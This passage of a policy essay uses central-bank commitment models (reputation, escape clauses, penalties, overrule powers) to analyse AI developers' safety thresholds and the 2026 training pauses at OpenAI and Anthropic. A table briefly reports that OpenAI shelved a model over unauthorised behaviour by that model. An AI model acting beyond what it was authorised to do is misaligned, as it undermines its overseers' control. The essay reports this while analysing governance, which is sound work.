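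δ × λk²/(1 − λ) ≥ λk²

This simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − λ. With k = 0.75 and θ = 1, the bank gains 0.28 this year by breaking its word and loses 0.56 next year, so it keeps its word if it values next year's losses at least half as much as this year's. Most institutions are more patient than that. A bank with λ = 0.75 needs a discount factor of only 0.25. It is more tempted to break its word, but it does so badly under discretion that the prospect of a year of distrust deters it more.

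With shocks, the gain from breaking a fixed promise of zero becomes λ(k + u)². In the same example, this is 3.8 after a two-point shock, far more than the loss from a year of distrust. The condition for the ideal rule is still δ ≥ 1 − λ, as long as people can see the shock. The bank is already responding to the shock under that rule, so cheating gains it only the extra λk². Reputation can therefore support a flexible promise better than a rigid one, but only if outsiders can check the reason for each exception.

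Barro and Gordon's own version gives a less hopeful answer. They assumed that every extra point of surprise inflation is worth the same to the bank, so that the loss is ½p² − b(p − e), where b is the value of a point of surprise. A bank with discretion then always chooses p = b. If people expect zero, breaking the promise gains the bank ½b². The year of distrust also costs it ½b², but that year lies in the future, so a bank that discounts the future at all will break a promise of zero. The lowest rate it will keep to is

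p = b(1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

With δ = 0.9, this is about a twentieth of b, so reputation removes most of the bias but not all of it. Similarly, a developer that could not credibly promise a long pause might credibly promise a short one.

Distrust can penalize a broken promise only if people notice the break. Stokey describes a study by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe of a central bank that can promise either a rate of money growth or an exchange rate. In their model, people see the exchange rate directly but have to infer money growth from the inflation that follows. Under a money-growth promise, bad luck sometimes looks like a broken promise, and the bank loses people's trust even though it did nothing wrong. A bank that can bind itself picks whichever instrument tracks inflation more closely, but a bank that relies on reputation may prefer the exchange rate even if it tracks inflation somewhat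 less well, because people can see whether the bank kept its promise.

An AI developer's capability thresholds are closely related to danger, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model has reached one. They could much more easily check a promise to publish a report by a certain date or to limit the size of a training run, though such promises are only loosely related to danger. A developer that relies on its reputation therefore has reason to make some of these cruder promises.

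It is also unclear how much losing trust hurts a developer. Amodei argues in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that reputation strongly affects hiring. He writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that when they tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in the practice. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 and in November completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The offering shows that the people who felt let down could not do much to stop the company from raising money, but it does not show that dropping the promise did no harm, because the investors were not the people who had relied on it.

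### When no next period is coming

Reputation restrains the bank only because another year will follow. If everybody knows which year is the last, the bank has no future trust to protect in that year, so it inflates, and people expect it to. The year before, the bank knows that people will distrust it next year whatever it does, so it has no reason to hold back either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the promise fails from the start.

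Later work softened this conclusion. David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that when others think a player might be the kind that always keeps its word, an opportunist can gain by imitating that kind for a long time. David Backus and John Driffill applied the idea to inflation in 1985. In their model, an opportunistic central bank keeps its promise of low inflation for years, then abandons it as the final period approaches.

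Reputation can fail even when the end is not certain. If the next period occurs with probability q, the condition for keeping the promise becomes δq ≥ 1 − λ. With θ = 1 and δ = 0.95, reputation no longer sustains the promise once q falls below about 0.53.

Some AI developers talk as if an end of this kind were near. They expect AI that can improve itself without human help, and the first company to build it might gain a permanent lead. A developer in that position would not care much what its staff or customers thought of it afterwards. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core plan is to build such AI and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

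But the companies also behave as if they expect to need other people for a long time. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. It has just sold shares to the public, and it needs its engineers every week. Staff can also punish a broken promise quickly. Suppose a developer sees a 50 percent chance of decisive AI within a year. At a constant rate, the chance in any one quarter is about 16 percent, so a developer that fears mass resignations within a quarter still has much to lose.

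Reputation can deter small departures from a commitment, where a developer weighs a quarter's advantage against a quarter's distrust. It is a much weaker deterrent to training or launching a model that might settle the race, because the gain could be permanent. Thresholds exist mainly for such models. No developer is clearly in its last period today, but reputation will probably be weakest when the most important thresholds come into force.

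A good record may not help outsiders much in judging a developer's motives. Stokey mentions a model by Christopher Phelan in which a greedy but intelligent and patient government can behave for long stretches like a benevolent one. Similarly, a developer of either kind could keep promises that require little sacrifice. People who run a company because they fear a catastrophe have more reason to hold back as the danger grows, whatever others think of them, but outsiders can learn whether they are such people only when holding back requires a large sacrifice.

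### Waiting before committing

Haubrich and Ritter let a government choose between rules and discretion every year, whereas economists had usually treated the choice as made once and for all. A government that keeps its discretion this year can still adopt a rule next year, but in their basic version one that adopts the rule can never leave it. Keeping discretion therefore has an extra value, like that of an option to buy something later.

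Haubrich and Ritter's numerical example sets k = 1, θ = 2, δ = 0.95 and the variance of the shocks at 1. If the government had to choose permanently between the rule and discretion, it would choose the rule. If it can wait, it adopts the rule only in a year when the shock is smaller than 1.02 points, and keeps its discretion in the other 30 percent of years. Discretion is better in a year with a large shock, which alone would put the cut-off at about 1.22. The value of waiting lowers it to 1.02. Raising the variance by a tenth lowers the cut-off further, to about 0.96, because more uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. Haubrich and Ritter call this the "bad news principle".

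The delay in the example is usually short. The chance that the government goes five years without committing is about 0.25%, or about 0.5% with the higher variance. If adopting a rule also has a drawback, the government waits for a calmer year, and if the drawback is large enough, it never commits.

In a further version, the government can leave the rule but incurs a loss when it switches. It tends to keep its current policy because it may soon want to switch back. Haubrich and Ritter see this pattern in American policy from 1979 to 1982. The Federal Reserve changed course only when inflation reached nearly 9 percent, then kept to the new course until inflation fell to around 4 percent.

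AI developers could use this argument to defend delaying strict thresholds until the science of testing improves. Amodei comes close to making it when he describes Anthropic's recent voluntary measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. The argument has some force, since a badly chosen threshold may lock a company into useless work.

But two features of the model do not carry over well. In the model, a government that waits a year to commit suffers one more year of inflation bias, and the rule is worth just as much later. A developer that delays its promise loses the people who would have joined because of it, and lawmakers may have moved on. The model's government also commits only in calm years, because in a year with a large shock it wants to be free to respond. A developer that waits to see how dangerous its next AI model is may be least willing to make a promise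 when others most want one.

### The pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence for discretion in AI comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their own work, in most cases apparently without any published threshold requiring it. The table lists the main steps.

| Step | Announced | Length | Stated reason | Did a published threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its training | 18 August | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Stronger controls after a security incident | Possibly |
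| OpenAI pauses training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | By 25 September | Until it is confident in added safeguards | A further security incident | It cited none |
| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | No end date | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | It cited its own standards, but no threshold |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | 30 November | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better protection of the model's weights and better alignment | No |
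| Anthropic waits before using a new model in research on improving later ones | 30 November | 14 days for each model, as a trial | A first step towards a limit on AI that improves itself | No |

OpenAI described the August pause in *Path to Astra*, and the Associated Press reported the one in September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* attributes the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. Amodei announced the steps of 30 November himself. He writes that Anthropic will adopt the 14-day wait "as an experiment". Häggström (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

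The August pause is the most likely exception. Two weeks after announcing it, OpenAI gave Astra a rating at which its 2023 framework did not allow development to continue unless safeguards lowered the rating, so that framework may have called for some restraint. But OpenAI linked the pause to the incident.

Anthropic's case is clearer. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*, under its February 2026 policy the company would consider a delay if it had a significant lead, or if there was strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models had robust protections. If rivals went ahead with weaker protections, it "will not necessarily delay". Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so nothing in that policy obliged him to wait. The 14-day wait came weeks after Anthropic declared its AI-research threshold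 met (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), but Amodei calls the measures voluntary and unilateral.

These pauses count against the view that companies never give up anything unless forced. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had also kept its Mythos model from general release for four months earlier in the year. He thought this had probably lost the company a large part of its lead. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, a risk that a company has legal reasons not to invent.

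The costs were limited, however. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, probably the same one. Both companies kept selling their existing models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, lists new Anthropic releases on 22 September and 9 November. Anthropic's old promise might have required a pause that Karnofsky thought could last about two years, far longer than any of the pauses with a stated length.

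The pauses also support the case for discretion. Most published thresholds concern what a model can do, but OpenAI stopped work because of what its models had done and because its controls had failed. A rule written in 2023 about capability levels might not have covered that, just as a fixed inflation rule does not cover an oil shock. A company that did only what its thresholds required might have continued training.

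But nobody could have relied on these pauses beforehand. No engineer took a job because OpenAI would stop training in September 2026, and no rival or legislator could plan around it. In the two-period argument, a promise helps by changing what people do in the first period, and an unexpected pause cannot do this. It can still reduce the danger at the time, and it may change what people expect next, since anyone who thought neither company would ever slow down has reason to reconsider.

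It is hard to say how far to revise that view, because outsiders see the pauses that happened but not the ones a company considered and rejected. A written threshold makes a missing pause a breach that somebody can point to. Without one, a developer that paused in five cases out of five would look the same from outside as one that paused in five out of fifty.

Even the pauses that happened are difficult to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The author still believes that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. A promise about money growth from Atkeson and Kehoe's bank would be similarly difficult to verify. A company can earn little trust through restraint that people cannot observe.

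The pauses also depended on the people in charge. Stokey studies a case in which farsighted and short-sighted governments alternate at random, so people never know which kind they will have next. If the short-sighted kind is likely enough, a simple rule is better, because it restrains that kind a great deal and does little harm when the farsighted kind governs. An AI company can change its leaders, and a newly listed one may come under pressure from new shareholders. So even someone who fully trusts the people who paused in 2026 could want a written commitment to bind their successors.

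Anthropic's 14-day wait differs from the other steps because the company announced it before the models it will apply to. Staff and rivals can now take it into account, so it is a small rule. Häggström calls the wait nearly too inadequate for words. He calculates that the waits would total 84 days even if six more generations of models followed once AI begins to improve itself, an assumption he considers optimistic. Tech Trenches objects that work on alignment and security is exempt, that Anthropic decides what counts as such work, and that the essay mentions nobody who would check. Anthropic also calls this an experiment, so it can end the wait without breaking a promise.

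Amodei also makes a much larger promise in his essay. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise has no threshold, test or date. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice in time and then stop. An engineer deciding whether to join Anthropic because of this promise could not tell which finding would trigger it.

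## Escape clauses: rules that allow for emergencies

An escape clause is a provision that allows departures from a rule in stated circumstances, usually for a limited time and with a penalty. Economists took up the idea around 1990 as a compromise between a fixed rule and full discretion. Outsiders can check an escape clause more easily than the ideal rule in the last section.

### Clauses, amendments, breaches and loopholes

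The developer could add an escape clause to its promise to withdraw any model with a certain level of hacking ability until new protections are ready. The clause might let it keep such a model running for named hospitals, for up to thirty days, if a public health authority declares in writing that withdrawal would endanger patients. Each time the developer used the clause, it would have to pay a large sum into a public fund.

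The developer could also relax its conduct by breach or amendment. It would breach the promise if it kept the model open to all its customers without a declaration from the authority, because the text does not permit that. It would amend the promise if it rewrote the text so that only a higher level of hacking ability counted, and the same conduct would then comply. An escape clause leaves the text unchanged, so the promise applies again on the thirty-first day without anybody having to restore it.

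A loophole is wording that lets a developer depart from its promise in a way that the people relying on it did not expect and would not have accepted. For example, the developer might call its model a "research preview" and argue that the promise covers only finished products. A badly written escape clause can also be a loophole. If the hospital clause applied "in exceptional circumstances" without defining them, the developer could claim such circumstances whenever it wanted to launch.

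A rule that covers every contingency needs no escape clause. The ideal rule in the inflation model does this by setting the right amount of inflation for every possible shock, so the bank never has to depart from it. An escape clause specifies when the main rule stops applying, often without specifying what happens next. It suits people who expect to recognise an emergency when they see one but cannot list the possible emergencies in advance.

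It also matters who decides that an emergency has arrived. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, distinguishes clauses with a binding trigger, which give policymakers discretion only when a specified event occurs, from clauses that policymakers invoke at their own judgement. The hospital clause is close to having a binding trigger, since the developer cannot issue the authority's declaration itself. If the clause read "when we judge that withdrawal would do more harm than good", the developer would decide when it applied.

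A binding trigger seems better but requires someone to enforce it. Obstfeld notes that a society able to enforce binding rules could do better still, for instance by requiring the ideal response to each large shock instead of leaving it to the bank. He therefore uses binding clauses mainly as a benchmark and asks how close policymakers would come to it if they decided for themselves.

### Rule in normal times, discretion after a large shock

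In *Monetary Policy Strategies* (1989), Robert Flood and Peter Isard of the International Monetary Fund made an early case for combining rules with discretion. A central bank would follow a simple rule that outsiders can verify, and use discretion after an unusually large shock. They considered a situation in which nobody knows exactly how the economy works or how likely each kind of shock is, so the bank cannot write the ideal rule, and waiting to study a rare shock properly would do harm. If the temptation to inflate is also strong, they find the mixture attractive.

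In the inflation model, large shocks deserve the exception because a few bad years account for much of what a bank could gain from discretion. As in the last section, a bank gains λ(k + u)² by breaking a promise of zero inflation that people believe. With k = 0.75 and λ = 0.5, that gain is 0.28 in a year without a shock and about 7 in a year with a three-point shock.

The clause does harm even in years when the bank doesn't use it. People know that the bank will sometimes use it, so they expect a little inflation on average and set wages accordingly. When no emergency comes and the bank keeps inflation at zero, those wages are slightly too high and employment falls below normal. The more often people expect the bank to use the clause, the further employment falls in years without an emergency.

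AI developers are partly in the situation Flood and Isard describe. The science of testing models is unsettled, and a developer may have to act on a rare event before understanding it. The comparison is weaker for the simple, verifiable rule they also propose, because an AI developer would be adding exceptions to a threshold that is already hard for outsiders to check.

### The power to overrule

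In 1992, the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed an escape clause that lets the government overrule the central banker. As Mihov and Sibert (2002) describe it in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, the government appoints a strict central banker, as Rogoff had suggested, who is independent in normal times. After a large shock, the government threatens to override a banker who does not respond, although it would incur a penalty for doing so.

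In this example, the very strict banker from the last section has θ = 10, the public has θ = 1, and k is 0.75. Suppose that overruling the banker adds 2 to the government's loss. If the banker sets inflation d percentage points away from what the public would want, the public loses an extra 2d², so the government overrules the banker only when d is more than one. The table assumes that people expect inflation of 0.10 percent, which is the average under this arrangement if the shocks are normally distributed with a variance of 1.5.

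| Shock | Inflation the banker would choose if left alone | Inflation the public would want | Inflation the banker sets under the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.5 points) | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Middling (2 points) | 0.26 | 1.42 | 0.42 |
| Extreme (4 points) | 0.44 | 2.42 | 1.42 |

After the small shock, the gap between banker and public is about half a point, and the government tolerates it. After the middling shock, the gap would be 1.17 points, so the banker gives way just enough to reduce it to one point. After the extreme shock, the banker gives way by almost a full point, accepting 1.42 percent inflation because the government would otherwise impose 2.42 percent, which the banker dislikes more. Because the banker can predict when the government would carry out its threat, the government never has to act or suffer the loss that acting would bring.

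In this example, the power to overrule the banker reduces the public's average loss from 1.82 to about 1.74. A milder banker with θ = 2 who cannot be overruled lowers it further, to 1.54, so the power does not fully make up for a badly chosen banker. Lohmann finds that if the government can choose both the banker and the cost of overruling, the arrangement beats both a banker who shares the public's preferences and a strict banker who cannot be overruled.

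Mihov and Sibert doubt that a government could do this. It would have to choose a banker with exactly the right preferences and set the cost of overruling the banker precisely. People would have to believe that it would overrule the banker in a crisis but not in ordinary times. Nobody can define a crisis exactly. British law, for example, allows the Treasury to instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", and an opportunistic government could claim that merely bad circumstances are extreme.

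Their own proposal produces similar behavior without a power to overrule. Two policymakers serve overlapping terms and publish their votes. Some policymakers always vote for zero inflation, others would like to respond to shocks, and the public cannot tell which is which. A flexible newcomer has reason to vote for zero in ordinary years, because a reputation for strictness will be useful later, but votes to respond when a shock is large enough. The committee thus keeps inflation low most of the time and responds to emergencies without a written definition of one. When shocks vary just enough to make a fixed rule and full discretion equally good, Mihov and Sibert find that the committee does better than both, whatever the mix of members. They assume a particular distribution of shocks and a particular way for the two members to compromise, so the result shows how such a committee can work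 but is not a guide to designing one.

Lohmann's model is useful for judging an AI company with an internal safety team. Suppose the team can block a launch, and the chief executive can overrule it but would have to explain why to the staff. If the team behaves like Lohmann's banker, it will block only the launches that the executive would give up rather than overrule it. Outsiders would see that the team had never been overruled, but from that record alone they could not tell whether it was independent or had learned which decisions the executive would overrule.

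### A cost that falls on the decision-maker

Obstfeld asked whether a penalty could make policymakers use an escape clause only when society would want them to. He had in mind the European Monetary System, in which governments fixed their exchange rates against each other but could change them under stress. In his model, foreign prices are constant, so a devaluation causes inflation of the same size. The model is otherwise the inflation model of the previous sections, with the same k, u and λ. Obstfeld allows only devaluations, and his shocks lie between −3 and +3 points, with small ones more likely than large ones.

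If the government keeps the exchange rate fixed, its loss is (e + k + u)², where e is the devaluation that people expected. If it uses the clause and devalues by the amount it finds best, its loss is (1 − λ)(e + k + u)², so using the clause reduces its loss by λ(e + k + u)².

Suppose k = 0.75, λ = 0.5, and society could bind the government to a trigger. The best trigger is a shock of 0.63 points. The government then devalues in 31 percent of years, and people expect a devaluation of 0.40 percent on average. A lower trigger would let the government cushion more shocks, but people would expect more devaluation and wages would be higher in every year.

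A government that decides for itself when to use the clause has no reason to stop at 0.63, because it ignores the effect on expectations, as in the two-period argument. Without a penalty, it would act as if it had full discretion.

If the government suffers a penalty c whenever it devalues, it uses the clause only when λ(e + k + u)² is greater than c. At the best trigger, this expression equals 0.5 × (0.40 + 0.75 + 0.63)², or about 1.58, so setting c to 1.58 makes the government use the clause in exactly the cases that society would choose. A token fine would be too small, since the required penalty is nearly as large as the public's total loss in an average year under this clause, which is about 1.75.

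The cost of using an escape clause has to fall on the policymaker, not on society. Obstfeld's example is a salary cut that goes to the government's budget, which makes the policymaker poorer but not society as a whole. A government might also lose political support by devaluing. If the cost falls on society, for example because a devaluation disrupts trade, it may still discourage the government from devaluing. But the government still ignores the effect of its conduct on expectations, and the public is worse off each time it devalues.

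The same distinction applies to AI. If a developer relaxes a safeguard and criminals then misuse its model, the victims bear most of the harm. That harm is a reason to make the promise, but it does little to deter the developer from departing from it unless liability law or lost business makes the developer bear some of the cost.

### How expecting a clause can bring about its use

The right penalty is not always enough. Suppose k = 1.5 and λ = 0.9, so that the government is more tempted to devalue and more willing to give way. The best trigger is now a shock of 1.44 points. Under the penalty that produces this trigger, the government devalues whenever e + k + u exceeds 3.42.

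If people expect an average devaluation of 0.48 percent, the government devalues after shocks above 1.44 points, which occur in 13.5 percent of years. The devaluation averaged over all years is then 0.48 percent, as people expected. If they instead expect 1.75 percent, wages rise to match, and unemployment will be high unless the government devalues. Using the escape clause is then worth the penalty after any shock above 0.17 points. Such shocks occur in about 45 percent of years, and the average devaluation is 1.75 percent, again as expected. The government, the penalty and the shocks are the same in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because people's expectations differ.

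The bad outcome is harmful even when the government keeps the exchange rate fixed, because wages were set in expectation of a devaluation that did not come. A country can go for years without devaluing and have high unemployment throughout. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy well, where unemployment was 12.0 percent in 1989 compared with 9.6 percent in the European Community as a whole. He added that Italy's large public debt gave people another reason to doubt the currency.

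The table shows his four cases, with k in percentage points (he writes 0.75 as 0.0075). A loss of 0.256 means that the typical shock would have to be 25.6 percent larger for a government following the ideal rule to do equally badly. The ideal rule depends on k and λ, so losses are comparable within a column but not between columns. The shares of years in the lower rows follow from his triggers.

| | k = 0.75, λ = 0.5 | k = 0.75, λ = 0.9 | k = 1.5, λ = 0.9 | k = 1.5, λ = 0.75 |
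|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with the best clause | 0.256 | 1.365 | 1.902 | 0.867 |
| Loss in other outcomes with the same penalty | None | 1.504 | 2.653 | 2.402 and 3.291 |
| Loss with a fixed rate | 0.414 | 2.162 | 2.162 | 1 |
| Loss with full discretion | 0.323 | 4.895 | about 10.66 | 3.359 |
| Share of years with a devaluation, best clause | 31% | 35% | 14% | 13% |
| Share of years with a devaluation, other outcomes | None | 52% | 45% | 83% and 99% |

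Obstfeld does not report a loss for discretion in the third case, so the figure here is calculated from his formulas. His text gives λ as 0.075 in the last case, but his results are consistent with 0.75.

With k = 0.75 and λ = 0.5, the clause beats both the fixed rate and discretion, and only one outcome is possible. These values describe the tempted but fairly cautious bank from the last section, which did slightly better with discretion than with a fixed rule. On the scale used there, the clause lowers its average loss from 1.88 to about 1.75.

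With k = 1.5 and λ = 0.75, the best clause lowers the loss only a little, from 3.75 under the fixed rate to 3.56 on that scale. If people expect the government to give way, the loss is 6.59 or 9.15. A society that saw more than about a 6 percent chance of the 6.59 outcome would do better without the clause. Obstfeld suggests that a country in this position might set the penalty so high that its government never devalues, which turns the clause back into a fixed rule.

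Obstfeld was surprised that lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.75 did not help. Part of the explanation may be that he counts only outcomes in which the government holds the rate in at least some years. With λ = 0.9, his formulas also allow an outcome in which it never does. If k = 1.5 and people expect the government to use the clause every year, they expect a devaluation of 13.5 percent. Even after the most favourable shock, e + k + u is then 12, far above the 3.42 that triggers a devaluation. So the government devalues every year, and the result is as bad as full discretion. The same can happen with k = 0.75 and λ = 0.9, where both outcomes he counts are better than a fixed rate. Of his four cases, only k = 0.75 with λ = 0.5 rules this out.

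A clause is therefore safest when the temptation is small and the decision-maker does not give way easily. Countries with a strong temptation have more reason to want a rule, but for them a rule with a clause may be worse than a rule without one. Obstfeld also tried to estimate which case is realistic. He imagined a determined opponent of inflation who would accept three years of unemployment two points above normal to reduce inflation permanently from 1 percent to zero. If k, the standing temptation, is zero, this behaviour implies a λ of about 0.74. If k is 1 percentage point, it implies a λ of about 0.50. Even a strict government may be in the range where clauses go wrong, but the estimate depends heavily on k.

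Choosing the penalty is harder in practice than in the model, because nobody knows the structure of the economy well enough to calculate it. Obstfeld considers penalties that grow with the size of the devaluation and concludes that they would help only if their designers had even more detailed knowledge.

### A clause that prevents its own use

Expectations can also help an escape clause work. *Discouraging Deviant Behavior in Monetary Economics* (Christiano and Takahashi, 2019) studies a central bank that normally raises interest rates by more than any rise in inflation. In the model, this policy can produce stable prices, but it can also produce runaway inflation if everyone expects it. The paper adds an escape clause with a published range for inflation. If inflation leaves the range, the bank abandons its usual policy and controls money growth directly until inflation returns.

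A firm that expects other firms to raise their prices sharply knows that high inflation would trigger the clause, and that the resulting rise in interest rates would cause a recession and reduce its costs. Its best response is to keep its own price low. Other firms reason the same way, so the high inflation never starts and the bank never uses the clause. The clause therefore keeps expectations of high inflation from fulfilling themselves, unlike in Obstfeld's model, where the government carries out the devaluation people expected.

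The economist John Cochrane had objected that such a clause works only by threatening something impossible, which people would ignore. Christiano and Takahashi reply that this follows from his assumption that output is fixed, which rules out the recession that makes the clause effective. They also criticise a proposal by Andrew Atkeson and colleagues to narrow the range to a single inflation rate, because tiny pricing mistakes by a few firms would then trigger the switch, with possibly substantial harm to the public.

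This clause makes policy stricter, so it is closer to a threshold commitment than to an escape clause as defined here. An AI developer's promise to pause if a model reaches a dangerous capability has the same form, a normal policy plus a drastic response outside a stated range. Both points about design carry over. People will ignore a threat the developer could not carry out, and a threshold that ordinary testing errors can trip will cause needless pauses. The clause's deterrent effect carries over less well. Firms avoid high inflation because they would lose from the bank's response, but a model can reach a dangerous capability whether or not anyone wants it to.

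### What the numbers would be for an AI developer

For an AI developer, k would again be the steady commercial pressure to launch, and λ would be the share of any pressure, steady or unexpected, that the developer allows to weaken its safeguards. A company whose leaders fear an accident much more than they want revenue has a low λ. The cost of departure, c, would be what the company and its leaders lose by invoking the clause, for example through resignations, lost customers, fines, or cuts in executives' pay.

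Nobody appears to have measured any of these, and there are only hints about their size. OpenAI's remark that its September pause came at a real competitive cost suggests that k is large. Anthropic's successful stock-market listing nine months after it dropped its promise to pause suggests that c was small, at least as far as investors were concerned. If so, AI developers are more like the cases in which Obstfeld's clause goes wrong than the one in which it is safe. But one remark and one share sale are not enough to put values into the formula, and his shocks and wages have no exact counterpart in AI.

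Expectations can also bring about the use of an escape clause in an AI developer's commitments. Suppose a developer may keep a model running past a threshold if withdrawing it would seriously harm the people who depend on it. Like the settlers on the flood plain, customers who expect the exception will come to depend on the model, and the developer can then invoke the clause honestly. Engineers who expect an exception also have less reason to finish the protections on time, and unfinished protections make an exception necessary. A trigger that customers and staff cannot bring about by expecting it, such as a criminal attack on hospitals, avoids much of this problem.

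A developer also differs from Obstfeld's government in that it usually sets its own penalty. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) models policymakers who choose how firmly to commit, where a firmer commitment carries a larger penalty if broken. They commit when the public already trusts them, when they care a good deal about inflation, and when the range of possible shocks is small. They commit either fully or not at all, although Cukierman and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of shocks they assumed. Raising the penalty has no clear effect on whether policymakers commit, because it lowers expected inflation but makes breaking the commitment after a bad shock more painful. Cukierman and colleagues use this to explain why Latin American governments with high inflation had not simply adopted the US dollar.

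The model also includes a policymaker who loses nothing by breaking a promise. This policymaker always makes the same announcement as the dependable one, since they lose nothing by doing so, and the public therefore can't tell the two apart from the wording. Similarly, if two AI developers had identical escape clauses, the public couldn't tell from the wording that one would lose half its safety staff by invoking its clause and the other would lose nobody.

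Cukierman and colleagues conclude that governments will make strong commitments only once they are unlikely to break them, and that by then the commitments might not be necessary. Similarly, an AI developer that sets its own penalty has an incentive to accept a heavy one only when it does not expect to reach the threshold soon.

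## Written exceptions in inflation targets and budget rules

Since 1990, dozens of countries have given their central banks a published inflation target, usually with some provision for missing it. Ben Bernanke and Frederic Mishkin, in *Inflation Targeting* (1997), called this "constrained discretion". The bank commits to an inflation rate over the next few years but chooses how to respond to each shock. Governments have written similar provisions into limits on their own borrowing. Central banks and finance ministries have used these exceptions often enough for outsiders to compare how they were worded with how they worked.

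### New Zealand's list of shocks

New Zealand adopted the first inflation target. A 1989 law required the finance minister and the governor of the Reserve Bank, the country's central bank, to set it in a signed public agreement. In the first one, published in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990), they agreed to bring inflation to between 0 and 2 percent by the end of 1992. They also listed the events that would reopen the target: a change in sales tax or similar taxes, a significant change in export or import prices, a crisis such as a natural disaster or a livestock disease, and a gap of at least half a point between the official price index and a second index the Bank would compile.

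After a shock to taxes or trade, the Bank had to send the minister a written estimate of the direct effect on prices, and the two then had 30 days to set any new target. The exception covered only that direct effect. If a new tax raised prices by 1 percent, the Bank could accept that increase, but it could not also allow for the higher wages that workers might demand in response. The agreement also ruled out wage or profit increases as grounds for reopening the target. This was careful drafting, because workers who expected such an exception could have triggered it by demanding higher wages.

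The government could also set the target aside by formal order, and then had 30 days to set a new one. This resembles the power to overrule a central banker that Lohmann proposed two years later. The final clauses, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Legislative and Judicial Notices* (1990), required the Bank to tell the minister if its policy might harm the financial system, and the two could then reconsider the target.

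Walsh (1996) explains in *Accountability in Practice* that the law made the governor, rather than a committee, personally answerable for policy and allowed the government to dismiss the governor if the Bank missed its goals. Inflation was low in the first years, averaging 1.35 percent between 1992 and 1994, compared with over 12 percent from 1973 to 1985.

In late 1994, inflation on the official index rose above 2 percent, and the Bank increasingly referred instead to "underlying" inflation, which it calculated itself. It had good reason to, because New Zealand's index included interest costs, so raising interest rates to fight inflation pushed the official figure up. But the Bank was now producing the number by which the minister judged it. When underlying inflation reached 2.1 percent in the year to March 1996, the minister immediately demanded a public explanation. The Bank's directors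 regretted the breach but wrote that it should not call into question the governor's "continued employment". Walsh thought there had been reasonable grounds for scepticism but found that the Bank kept its credibility. He thought it had earned this by holding the official figure within the range from 1991 to 1994.

Underlying inflation rose further, to 2.4 percent in the year to December 1996. That month, the governor, Donald Brash, and a newly formed coalition government widened the target range to 0 to 3 percent, so the 2.4 percent rate no longer breached the target. In the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Annual Report 1997*, Brash wrote that he had not pushed for the change and saw some risk that people would expect higher inflation, but that it had reduced the "risk to the Bank's reputation".

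Under the 1996 text, published in the New Zealand Gazette's *Policy Targets Agreement* (1997), a listed shock no longer led to an amendment setting a new target, as it had under the 1990 provision. Inflation could instead leave the range for a while, and the Bank had to publish its estimate of the shock's effect and the steps it was taking to keep that effect temporary. This made the 1996 provision an escape clause in the strict sense, unlike the 1990 one. By 2002, according to a later Gazette notice, the list had become a set of examples of events whose effects would normally be temporary.

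No governor lost the job for missing the inflation target. The Morgan Foundation's *Reserve Bank Begins to Lose its Credibility on Inflation*, written by critics while Brash was governor, complained that inflation had been above the permitted range for seven consecutive quarters and that the board would not censure anyone. The NZ Herald later reported that the board had endorsed the next governor, Alan Bollard, although inflation was forecast to be above his range for two years. The blog Croaking Cassandra's *Thinking about the MPC* argues that accountability with personal consequences is hard to achieve, and is most plausible when someone's term comes up for renewal.

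### The Czech National Bank's exceptions

The Czech National Bank decides for itself when the exceptions to its inflation target apply. *Escape clauses pertaining to the new inflation target* lists the exceptions for the 2002 to 2005 targets. They were large movements in world commodity prices, exchange rate movements unrelated to the Czech economy or the bank's own policy, major changes in farming conditions, natural disasters, changes in state-regulated prices that would move inflation by more than 1 to 1.5 percentage points, and sudden changes in sales taxes and duties.

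The bank checks its inflation forecast for the date when a change in interest rates would have the most effect. If the forecast is outside the target range and the bank concludes that a listed shock is the cause, it may leave interest rates alone and accept a temporary miss. It explains the decision in its minutes, press conferences and inflation reports. It sets no deadline for returning to the target range, because it expects inflation to go back to its earlier path once the shock passes.

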